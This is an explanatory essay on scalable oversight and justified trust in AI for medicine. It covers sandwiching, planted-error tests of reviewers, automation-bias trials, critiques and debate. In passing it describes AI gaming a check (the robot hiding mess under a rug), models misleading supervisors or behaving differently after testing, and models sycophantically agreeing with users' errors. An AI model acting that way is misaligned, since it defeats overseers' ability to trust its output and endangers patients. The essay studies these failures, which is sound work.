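# Scalable oversight and justified trust in AI for medicine and disaster response

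## Relying on an AI whose answers its users cannot check

Scalable oversight is a set of methods for supervising AI systems whose outputs people cannot reliably judge unaided. The idea comes from research on how to train AI, but doctors now face the same problem in ordinary work. For example, a family doctor with a question about a patient's abnormal blood count would normally send an electronic consultation, a written question to a specialist who reads the patient's record and replies with advice. The doctor can now ask a chatbot instead and, within seconds, get some tests to order, a drug with its dose, and a date for follow-up. These all look reasonable, but the doctor asked because they did not know the answer, so they are badly placed to judge whether this one is right.

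In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured the harm that could result if a doctor followed an AI's advice. They rebuilt 100 cases from real electronic consultations at Stanford and had specialists rate the possible actions in each. They then tested 20 large language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots) and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error with the potential for severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A missing test is harder for a family doctor to catch than a suspicious dose, because the answer contains nothing to look up.

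Many doctors are in this position. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of responding US physicians said they used AI for at least one task in their practice. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care, which is close to what the family doctor wants.

### Why ordinary supervision fails

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with an office-cleaning robot. Someone who spent a few hours inspecting the office could say how well the robot had done, but nobody has time to do this for every attempt the robot makes during training. The trainers therefore rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained this way may learn to pass the check without cleaning properly, for example by pushing the mess under the rug. Scalable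 oversight in this original sense means getting more use out of a small number of careful judgments. For instance, the system might learn which quick checks predict the careful judgment, and under what conditions they stop doing so.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably in a way that keeps working after the models reach broadly human-level performance. This is a substantial change from 2016 because the supervisor may now lack the knowledge to judge a model's work, and more time would not supply it. The office owner in the 2016 example can recognize a clean room and lacks only the time to check. Bowman and colleagues also want methods that still work when a model is acting to mislead its supervisors.

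Together, the two papers give three reasons why having a person review and correct the work may not be enough. The reviewer may have too little expertise, like the family doctor. There may also be too many outputs. A service that issues 400 recommendations a day would need twenty hours of physician time daily to give each one three minutes, and Wu and colleagues expect health systems to move away from case-by-case review for this sort of reason. Even a reviewer who knows the subject may have too little time. Bowman and colleagues deliberately created this condition by giving people five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* adds that a system which pauses for human approval needs something safe to do while it waits. A cleaning robot can stand still, but a system that directs rescue teams in a flood may have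 no harmless way to wait.

A shortage of reviewers and a shortage of expertise need different remedies. Hiring more family doctors to read the chatbot's answers would increase the number reviewed, but it wouldn't add expertise. Specialists could provide that expertise, but sending them every answer would bring back the delay that people used the chatbot to avoid.

### What makes trust justified

People who buy or approve these systems often say they want users to trust them, but "trust" can mean several different things. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) treats trust as an attitude of a person and trustworthiness as a property of a system. It reports that a user's expertise and personality also predict how much they trust, so two doctors can feel differently about the same tool. Willingness to delegate is also distinct from trust, since a doctor with a full waiting room may hand a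 task to a tool they have doubts about. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that the trust people report can differ from the trust they show in their behavior. Either can exist without good grounds, so a survey of satisfied users is weak evidence that a system is safe.

*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), describes two mistakes people can make in deciding whether to trust an AI system. They can trust a system that does not deserve it (misplaced trust), which leads to harm, or refuse to trust one that does (unjustified mistrust) and lose its benefits. In medicine, either mistake can hurt patients.

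Justified trust means relying on a system only as much as its measured reliability on the task at hand warrants.

*Reliance* is what a doctor does with an AI's answer, regardless of how the doctor feels about it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about lawyers but draws on research in aviation and medicine, reduces reliance to how often users accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. A doctor who accepts every answer would score 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second.

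Basing trust on measurement rules out trust that is appropriate only by luck. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that a person can trust a system the right amount for reasons unrelated to its trustworthiness. For example, a doctor might accept every answer from a tool that happens to be excellent. The patients do fine, but the doctor would have accepted a bad tool's answers too.

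The phrase *the task at hand* is needed because a single system can be more reliable on some tasks than on others. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that trusting an AI always means trusting it to keep to a particular "contract" in a particular context, and that people discussing trust should state the contract. They imagine a model that is right half the time, no better than a coin flip. If its users can tell which kinds of case it gets right, they can sensibly rely on it for those. Conversely, a system with a good average can be unreliable on some tasks. Suppose a tool is right on 95% of skin questions and 65% of neurological ones, in equal numbers. Its average is 80%, and a doctor who assumes that figure applies to both will trust it too little on skin and too much on neurology.

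Everyday experience with a system is a poor substitute for measuring its errors. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have grounds to. A run of satisfactory answers raises reliance, and severe failures are too rare to bring it back down. The lowest rate of potentially severe errors that Wu and colleagues found was 2.9% of cases. If errors occur independently, a doctor who consults that system on 20 cases has about a 55% chance of encountering none, and a doctor who does encounter one may not recognise it.

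### Sandwiching: a way to test the supervision

If users cannot check the answers, how could anyone find out whether their supervision works? Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a design called sandwiching. It places the model between people who know less than it does and people who know more. Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a procedure:

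1. Researchers choose a task on which the model knows more than ordinary people but performs worse than experts.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model. They may question it, compare its answers or retrain it. They may not get any help from the experts, and that includes anything the experts have already written.
3. The non-experts stop when they are convinced that the model is doing the task well.
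4. The experts come in only now. They score the result against what the same model does under their own careful supervision.
5. The researchers revise the method and repeat, until they can say whether it works, how often it fails and how harmful the failures are likely to be.

Bowman and colleagues, using an example from Cotra, ask whether a group of non-clinicians could get GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to give only appropriate medical advice without asking a clinician or opening a medical book. GPT-3 had learned from far more medical research than any clinician could read, but also from outdated studies, debunked ones and many uninformed social media posts. By default, it imitated whatever kind of text the question resembled. The group might phrase each question in many different ways and keep only the answers that stay the same and come with reasonable-sounding evidence. That would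 remove some random mistakes, but probably not a false belief that thousands of web pages repeat, because the model would repeat it consistently too.

Sandwiching is useful because it tests the people and the model together. A model's exam score doesn't measure whether a family doctor would notice its mistakes. A sandwiching test compares what the non-experts believed they had achieved (step 3) with what they had actually achieved (step 4), so a method that produces confidence without accuracy fails. Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with answer keys in place of experts, and people who chatted with an unreliable model did better than either the model or the people alone. The physician study by Wu and colleagues has a similar structure, with generalists in the middle of the process and specialists' ratings at the end, but it was designed to measure the quality of care plans, and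 the doctors could consult ordinary references.

There are limits to what a good sandwiching result would prove. The test needs experts who know the right answer, and for some medical questions and many disaster decisions nobody does, at least not in time. Cotra expects that methods that work for several levels of human expertise would probably keep working once a model passes the best experts, a reasonable guess that sandwiching cannot check. Cotra also accepts that the approach does not directly deal with a model that behaves well during testing and differently afterwards.

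### Where the human stands

In practice, humans supervise an AI by reviewing every output, reviewing selected outputs, or auditing it after it acts. A single programme in Utah includes all three, at least on paper. In January 2026 the state announced that a chatbot from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible.

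According to Healthesystems, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how the chatbot is designed to pass any request that needs more attention to a doctor. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians are to audit every decision after it is made, and the contract does not appear to require review beforehand. In July 2026 doctors were still reviewing every order, and the company expected to move to automated renewals soon.

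Whether reviewing every AI answer is the safest arrangement depends on what the reviewer can do. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. They warn that overseers who lack these are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so. A hurried reviewer is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

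Reviewing only selected cases lets reviewers focus on the ones that matter, provided the selection is good. If the AI selects the cases, a human may never see an answer that is wrong but confident. The AI has to be a good judge of which of its own actions are risky, a difficulty that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* identified in 2016.

An audit gives reviewers more time, and the hospital can choose specialists to do it. But it happens after the patient has taken the medication, so it mostly protects later patients and works best for errors that can still be reversed when the audit finds them.

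### The questions to answer, in order

Anyone deciding whether to approve an AI whose answers its users cannot check needs answers to five questions. Their order matters because each answer determines what the next question is about.

1. **What is claimed?** "The AI is accurate" is too vague to test. A usable claim names the task, the patients, the users and the result, for example that the chatbot renews these 192 drugs for adults with stable conditions with no more harmful renewals than a physician would make.

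2. **Compared with what?** The alternative to AI advice may be a specialist's reply next week, a generalist's unaided judgment, or nothing. Wu and colleagues scored a policy of doing nothing and found potential for severe harm in 37% of their cases, worse than any model they evaluated. A family doctor who could get a specialist's answer the same afternoon faces a much harder comparison for the AI to win.

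3. **Who catches the errors?** The answer should be a person with a known amount of time per case, access to the information that would reveal a mistake, and authority to overrule the system. "A clinician remains in the loop" does not establish any of those.

4. **What studies show it?** They should test the claim from question 1, against the alternative from question 2, with the reviewers from question 3. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. Agreement is also a different thing from accuracy: the figure leaves open who was right in the other 9%, and how many mistakes the physicians approved among the 91%. The state has begun an independent review.

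5. **What would stop the use?** In March 2026, eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the pilot, and it was still running in July under a five-member board with no doctors on it. Whoever was right about the risk, a stopping rule needs a threshold and a person with the power to act on it, and the time to settle them is before the first patient.

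## Measuring whether human reviewers catch the AI's errors

Nobody knew in advance which of the Utah chatbot's recommendations were wrong, so the 91% agreement rate can't show how many mistakes the physicians caught. A planted-error test can measure how many mistakes reviewers catch by using cases with well-established answers. The tester prepares a correct AI output for some cases and a wrong one for the others, then gives them all to the reviewers without saying which are which. The reviewers have their usual time per case and their usual reference material.

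The catch rate, d, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewers correct. A reviewer who notices a wrong dose but replaces it with another wrong dose has not caught the error. The false override rate, f, is the share of right outputs that the reviewers replace with a wrong decision. It is measured alongside d because a reviewer who rejects every output could still have a high catch rate.

To work out what review does to patients, the tester also needs the AI's own error rate, e. This has to come from ordinary cases, because the share of wrong outputs in the test is whatever the tester chose. After review, an error remains if the AI was wrong and the reviewer missed it, or if the AI was right and the reviewer spoiled it:

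error after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose a hospital's AI is wrong 10% of the time, and reviewers fix 40% of its errors but change 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. In 1,000 outputs, the AI makes 100 errors. The reviewers fix 40 and leave 60. They also introduce 45 errors among the 900 right answers, which brings the total to 105, or 10.5%, slightly more than the AI makes alone.

If the same reviewers check 1,000 answers from a better AI, one that is wrong only 2% of the time, they correct 8 of its 20 errors but change 49 of its 980 right answers to wrong ones. The error rate after review is 6.1%, about three times that of the AI alone.

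An agreement rate would not show any of this. The reviewers in the first example change 85 outputs in 1,000, so they agree with the AI 91.5% of the time, almost exactly the Utah figure. Flawless reviewers of an AI that is wrong 9% of the time would agree with it almost as often, 91% of the time.

### When review helps

Review reduces the number of errors when the reviewers fix more outputs than they spoil, which means ed > (1 − e)f. Dividing both sides by ef gives the condition

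d/f > (1 − e)/e

If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the catch rate has to be more than 9 times the false override rate for review to help, and for the reviewers above it is only 8 times. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the catch rate has to be more than 49 times the false override rate. These reviewers couldn't reach that even if they caught every error, because 100% is only 20 times their false override rate of 5%. As the AI improves, review becomes harder to justify unless false overrides become rarer too. In general, review helps only if e is greater than f/(d + f), which is about 11% for these reviewers.

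All this treats errors as equally bad, and they aren't. A missed heart attack is far worse than an unnecessary blood test. Let H be the average harm that the caught errors would have done, and h the average harm of a false override. Review then reduces harm when

d/f > (1 − e)/e × h/H

If the caught errors are ten times as harmful as the false overrides, the threshold for the 2% AI drops from 49 to 4.9. The reviewers easily exceed it, even though they triple the number of errors. This difference in harm is probably the best argument for keeping a mediocre reviewer.

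But the argument depends on which errors the reviewers catch. If they notice odd-looking doses but overlook missing tests, H may be small, since most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had made up in its medical information, and did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. Testers should therefore plant omissions as well as wrong statements, and report the catch rate for severe errors separately.

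Planting more errors also makes the measured catch rate more precise. If a group catches 4 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate is 12% to 74%. Catching 40 out of 100 narrows the interval to 30% to 50%.

### How many planted errors do doctors catch?

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Even people who look for information themselves may already have the machine's output in mind, and so mostly notice whatever supports it.

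The review describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues planted errors in suggested mammogram ratings. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists' catch rate is the share of mammograms they rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong, and their false override rate is the share they rated incorrectly when the suggestion was correct. The last column shows the result of the break-even formula.

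| Readers | Catch rate | False override rate | Review helps if the AI's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% |

Experienced readers caught the AI's errors more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. But if the AI had been wrong less than 28% of the time, even the most experienced readers would have added more errors than they removed on this scoring, and a hospital would be unlikely to buy an AI that is wrong more often than that. The scoring is harsh, since neighbouring BI-RADS categories can differ little in their consequences. The AI in the study was also wrong far more often than a radiologist would expect of a real product.

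Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects reviewers from AI errors. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, appeared in *NEJM AI* in April 2026. It enrolled 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half the physicians got unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

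Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with unmodified advice scored 84.9% and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

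These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because half the cases in the second group contained no error. If that group did as well as the other on the error-free cases, its average score on the three flawed cases would be about 28 points lower. The averages also include participants who did not consult ChatGPT, since using it was optional. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted it. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it did not solve the problem. A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tests a remedy.

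### Is it the AI, or any wrong advice?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result shows the effect of wrong information in general. The trial compared good and bad advice from ChatGPT. It had no group that received the same bad advice from a colleague or a textbook, so it can't show that physicians are especially credulous towards machines.

It also lacked a group that received no advice, and doctors can make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians reached the AI's wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases when they could see it, and in 19 of 47 when the researchers had hidden it. Someone who saw only the first group's results would have attributed all 29 errors to the AI. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

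The objection seems right about what the trial can establish, but a hospital still needs to know how much harm a wrong output does, even if a wrong textbook would do the same harm. The objection does matter for choosing a remedy. If the problem is wrong advice in general, warning doctors about AI in particular does not address the cause.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also argue that uniform scepticism is the wrong response, and the formula supports them. Suppose a warning makes the imaginary reviewers twice as likely to overrule any output, right or wrong, so that they catch 80% of errors and spoil 10% of right answers. With the AI that is wrong 2% of the time, the error rate after review rises from 6.1% to 10.2%. To be useful, a warning must help reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones.

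In practice, reviewers do miss out on gains in accuracy by doubting an AI too much. At the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI beat 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but its assistance did not improve their average performance because they gave its output too little weight. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI flagged every severe case of aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. Five cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases without the AI and did only slightly better when they could see its flags.

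In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of images, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. They corrected 384 of their initial errors but turned 46 right diagnoses into wrong ones. In the 104 cases where they disagreed with the AI and rejected its recommendation, their final diagnosis was right only 33 times, so they would have done better to accept its recommendations more often.

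### When a reliable AI goes wrong

A system can also deteriorate after its users have learned to rely on it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated this with 48 participants who classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal and were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its recommendations were correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and the picture on the screen came from different recordings, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

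Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. The first figure is in some ways worse, because accepting every recommendation in that block would have scored 90%. Nine of its recommendations were right and one was wrong, so an average of 81.5% means that participants overturned between 9.5% and 20.6% of the right ones, depending on how often they caught the wrong one. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so 58.3% is the share of errors that participants caught. Guessing at random between normal and abnormal would have caught 50%.

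Schlicker and colleagues offer two definitions of successful oversight: the human and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do at least as well as the human alone. From the second block onwards, participants met only the first definition, because they corrected some of the AI's errors but did worse than unaided participants. The residual-error formula also tests only the first. Anyone replacing an existing service with AI plus review needs to test the second as well, because review could look successful while patients get worse diagnoses than before.

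Few participants noticed the decline. Only 12.5% mentioned it unprompted, and 37.5% reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale while the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong. A hospital that relies on clinicians' complaints to detect such a decline may detect it late.

This is a small laboratory study, and its authors acknowledge its limits. Final-year medical students made up 37.5% of the participants, none of whom had a patient in front of them, and few real systems fall to 0% in four steps. The blocks always came in the same order, and the last one combined a failing AI with mismatched sound and pictures, so the study cannot separate their effects. But real clinicians face interruptions and a queue of patients, which probably makes a gradual fault harder to spot.

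### Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing

Showing reviewers the AI's reasons might help them catch its errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. A standard AI model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations that marked the parts of the image behind the prediction. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them, and the difference between those two losses was not statistically significant.

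The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes biased models whose explanations made the fault visible by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density. Even with these explanations, the clinicians' accuracy didn't recover. Without explanations, a biased prediction lowered accuracy about four times as much as a standard prediction raised it, so the clinicians would have been more accurate without AI if more than about a fifth of the predictions they saw were biased.

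Language models explain their reasoning in fluent prose, which may be more persuasive than a highlighted X-ray. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from a harmless mole in 12 photographs. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, while others also read a language model's explanation.

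| What the participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanation produced a larger average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8, because the AI was usually right. But it also made the AI's mistakes more damaging, and reviewers caught fewer of them, including some that would involve melanomas. A buyer who compared only the averages would choose the explanations without seeing this harm.

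The same study gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Their accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. Medical students deferred more to the AI on the same task, which gives this interpretation some support. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence.

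But the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, so the AI had few chances to talk them out of a right answer. Their accuracy may have stayed level on the cases the AI got wrong because they were usually wrong both before and after seeing its answer, which would mean they caught few of its errors. The result is weak evidence that family doctors can safely review an AI's dermatology diagnoses.

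### Learning from what happens to patients

Doctors who miss a tool's errors at first might still learn from patients' outcomes that it is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with an invented disease and drug. In the first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and the other half barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

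The labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians nevertheless treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug on a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer for both groups was 50. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other.

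How the physicians used the label helps explain why they didn't notice that it was wrong. They gave the drug to fewer patients in the second group, so about 48% of that group should have recovered, compared with 65% of the first, based on the programmed recovery rates. The label would have looked correct to a physician who only watched who got better. To find the error, physicians had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group.

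In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was now zero. The physicians gave average ratings of 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" group and 47.2 for the other group, so they had accepted the false label and also believed that a useless drug worked.

Vinas and colleagues consider a more charitable explanation, that doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and that with an unknown disease these physicians had almost nothing but the label to go on. That may excuse how they treated the patients, but it is a weaker excuse for their ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public without presenting the labels as the work of an AI. This fits the view of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu that the source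 of wrong information may matter less than the fact that it is wrong.

### Should the reviewer decide first?

The usual remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that its answer cannot influence theirs. Psychologists call this kind of measure cognitive forcing. Half the participants in the heart-sound trial worked this way, but it did not improve performance overall. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, so deciding first should have helped most. Participants who decided first got 52.1% right after seeing the AI's recommendations, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the recommendations first.

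Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that decided first, confidence in their own initial answers fell from block to block, even though those answers got no less accurate. Someone who believes the AI is 96% accurate and finds it disagreeing with them more and more often may well conclude that their own judgment is getting worse.

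Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested whether physicians do better when they consult an AI before or after making their own decision, using an AI that was mostly right. Seventy US physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise both. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they decided first and then consulted the AI, and 85% when they saw its analysis first. The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points between the two orders, so the three-point gap could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9% better, a statistically significant difference.

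The AI may be part of the explanation. Physicians who decided first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI's analysis, which was supposed to be independent, tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A simple fix would be to withhold the physician's answer until the AI has produced its own.

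Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial shows how much physicians gain from good advice but very little about whether they would catch bad advice. The trial by Schlicker and colleagues provides evidence about bad advice but little about good advice. Neither trial favours deciding before seeing the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues found no difference in final accuracy between physicians who decided first and those who saw the AI's answer first. In their sample, the physicians who saw the AI's answer first were more likely to be right, but only when the AI was right. Xu and colleagues still recommend deciding first, but their accuracy results don't seem to support that recommendation.

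Having reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's, at least for a sample of cases, also shows what they would have done without the AI. Everett and colleagues could see from such records that scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician consulted the AI, and fell in 12. A hospital that always shows the AI's answer first can't make that comparison. Forming their own view first may also help doctors keep their skills.

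### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, in medicine and elsewhere, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large gain, but worse by 0.23 standard deviations than whichever of the two was better alone.

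Which of them was better made a large difference. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed the people, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single set of experiments:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
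| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's verdicts to reject, and the family doctor with the chatbot is in a similar position.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved enormously since. If anything, this increases the number of medical tasks where the AI is better alone. In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), clinicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of difficult kidney cases unaided and 57.5% with AI support. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. Clinicians rarely abandoned a right answer because of the AI, so most of the gap between assisted clinicians and GPT-5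 must have come from good advice that the clinicians didn't take or couldn't recognise.

A higher AI score on written cases is not enough reason for a hospital to remove the clinician. In a written case, someone has already taken the history and done the tests. The law may also require a person to decide. If it does, the realistic comparison is between a clinician using the AI and a clinician working alone, and on average clinicians do clearly better with the AI.

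Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference overall. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2026 reanalysis of the same studies, found that human-AI teams tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone when participants received explanations and also learned how their decisions had turned out. With explanations but no such feedback, the teams tended to do worse than the better of the two. The reanalysis compares different experiments, so other differences between them could be responsible. Its results don't necessarily conflict with those of Vinas and colleagues, whose physicians did get feedback, because learning that one patient recovered reveals very little about whether a label was right, whereas a reviewer who learns the correct diagnosis can see at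 once whether the AI was wrong.

Planted errors can supply this second kind of feedback. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) proposes that organisations seed known errors into the work that people review, measure how many the reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer. A hospital could do this with past cases, where a missed error can't reach a patient, and then show each reviewer which errors they missed and which right answers they overturned. The hospital could find out whether the feedback works by giving it to half its reviewers and then testing everyone again on new cases.

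## Helping a reviewer judge: critiques, two-sided arguments and debate

Practising on planted errors can show reviewers what they tend to miss, but it won't give a family doctor a haematologist's knowledge. The AI may have some of that knowledge even when its answer is wrong. Researchers have therefore designed procedures that use it to help a less knowledgeable person judge the AI's answers. In their experiments, the judge decides which answer is right and is usually a person, but sometimes a weaker AI model.

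These procedures assume that checking a specific claim is easier than working out a whole answer. A family doctor may not know what is causing an abnormal blood count, but can look up whether one of the patient's drugs lowers white cells.

### What the judge sees

In free questioning, the judge has a chat window and can ask the model anything. This should expose false answers more often than it casts doubt on true ones, because the model has to support a false answer with other false claims, which may change when the judge clears the conversation and asks again. Participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues put each possible answer to the model as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between. They also found that the model readily accepted corrections and sometimes agreed with their misunderstandings. A doctor leaning towards a wrong diagnosis could easily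 get such a model to agree.

A critique is a list of possible flaws in an answer, usually written by a second AI or a second run of the AI that gave the answer. The judge sees it alongside the answer, which should help because a real flaw is easier to confirm than to find. Critiques could especially help with omissions, since they can name a missing test. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which people found about 50% more flaws in written summaries when shown AI critiques than they did without help. But AI critics also invent flaws, so critiques could raise the false override rate as well as the catch rate.

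A judge can also read arguments for both answers, with the AI making the best case it can for each and rebutting neither. People who have seen one answer tend to notice whatever supports it (confirmation bias), and considering the opposite answer weakens this tendency. The case for the wrong answer also has to include something false or leave something out, which the case for the right answer may reveal.

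In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. This method helps the judge least in finding the truth, because nobody argues the other side, and researchers use it mainly as a comparison. They usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant instead argues for whichever answer it would have given anyway. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy, and this applies to the family doctor with the chatbot.

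Whether the AI consultant chooses its own answer strongly affects the results. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time when it chooses. A judge who always believes it scores 90% in open consultancy, where it chooses, but only 50% in ordinary consultancy, where researchers assign it the correct answer half the time. A procedure can therefore beat ordinary consultancy by a wide margin and still do worse than accepting the AI's own answer.

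In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and attack each other's arguments. The judge picks a winner after seeing the whole exchange. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. A false answer needs supporting claims, at least one of which must be wrong, and the opponent has the knowledge to find the wrong claim and a reason to point it out. If this holds, an AI trained to win debates should learn to argue for the truth.

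### An invented debate about a blood test

Suppose a 70-year-old man with rheumatoid arthritis has anaemia with unusually small red cells. His ferritin, a protein that reflects the body's iron stores, is within the normal range. His family doctor wants to know whether he is short of iron, because iron deficiency in a man his age can come from a bleeding bowel cancer.

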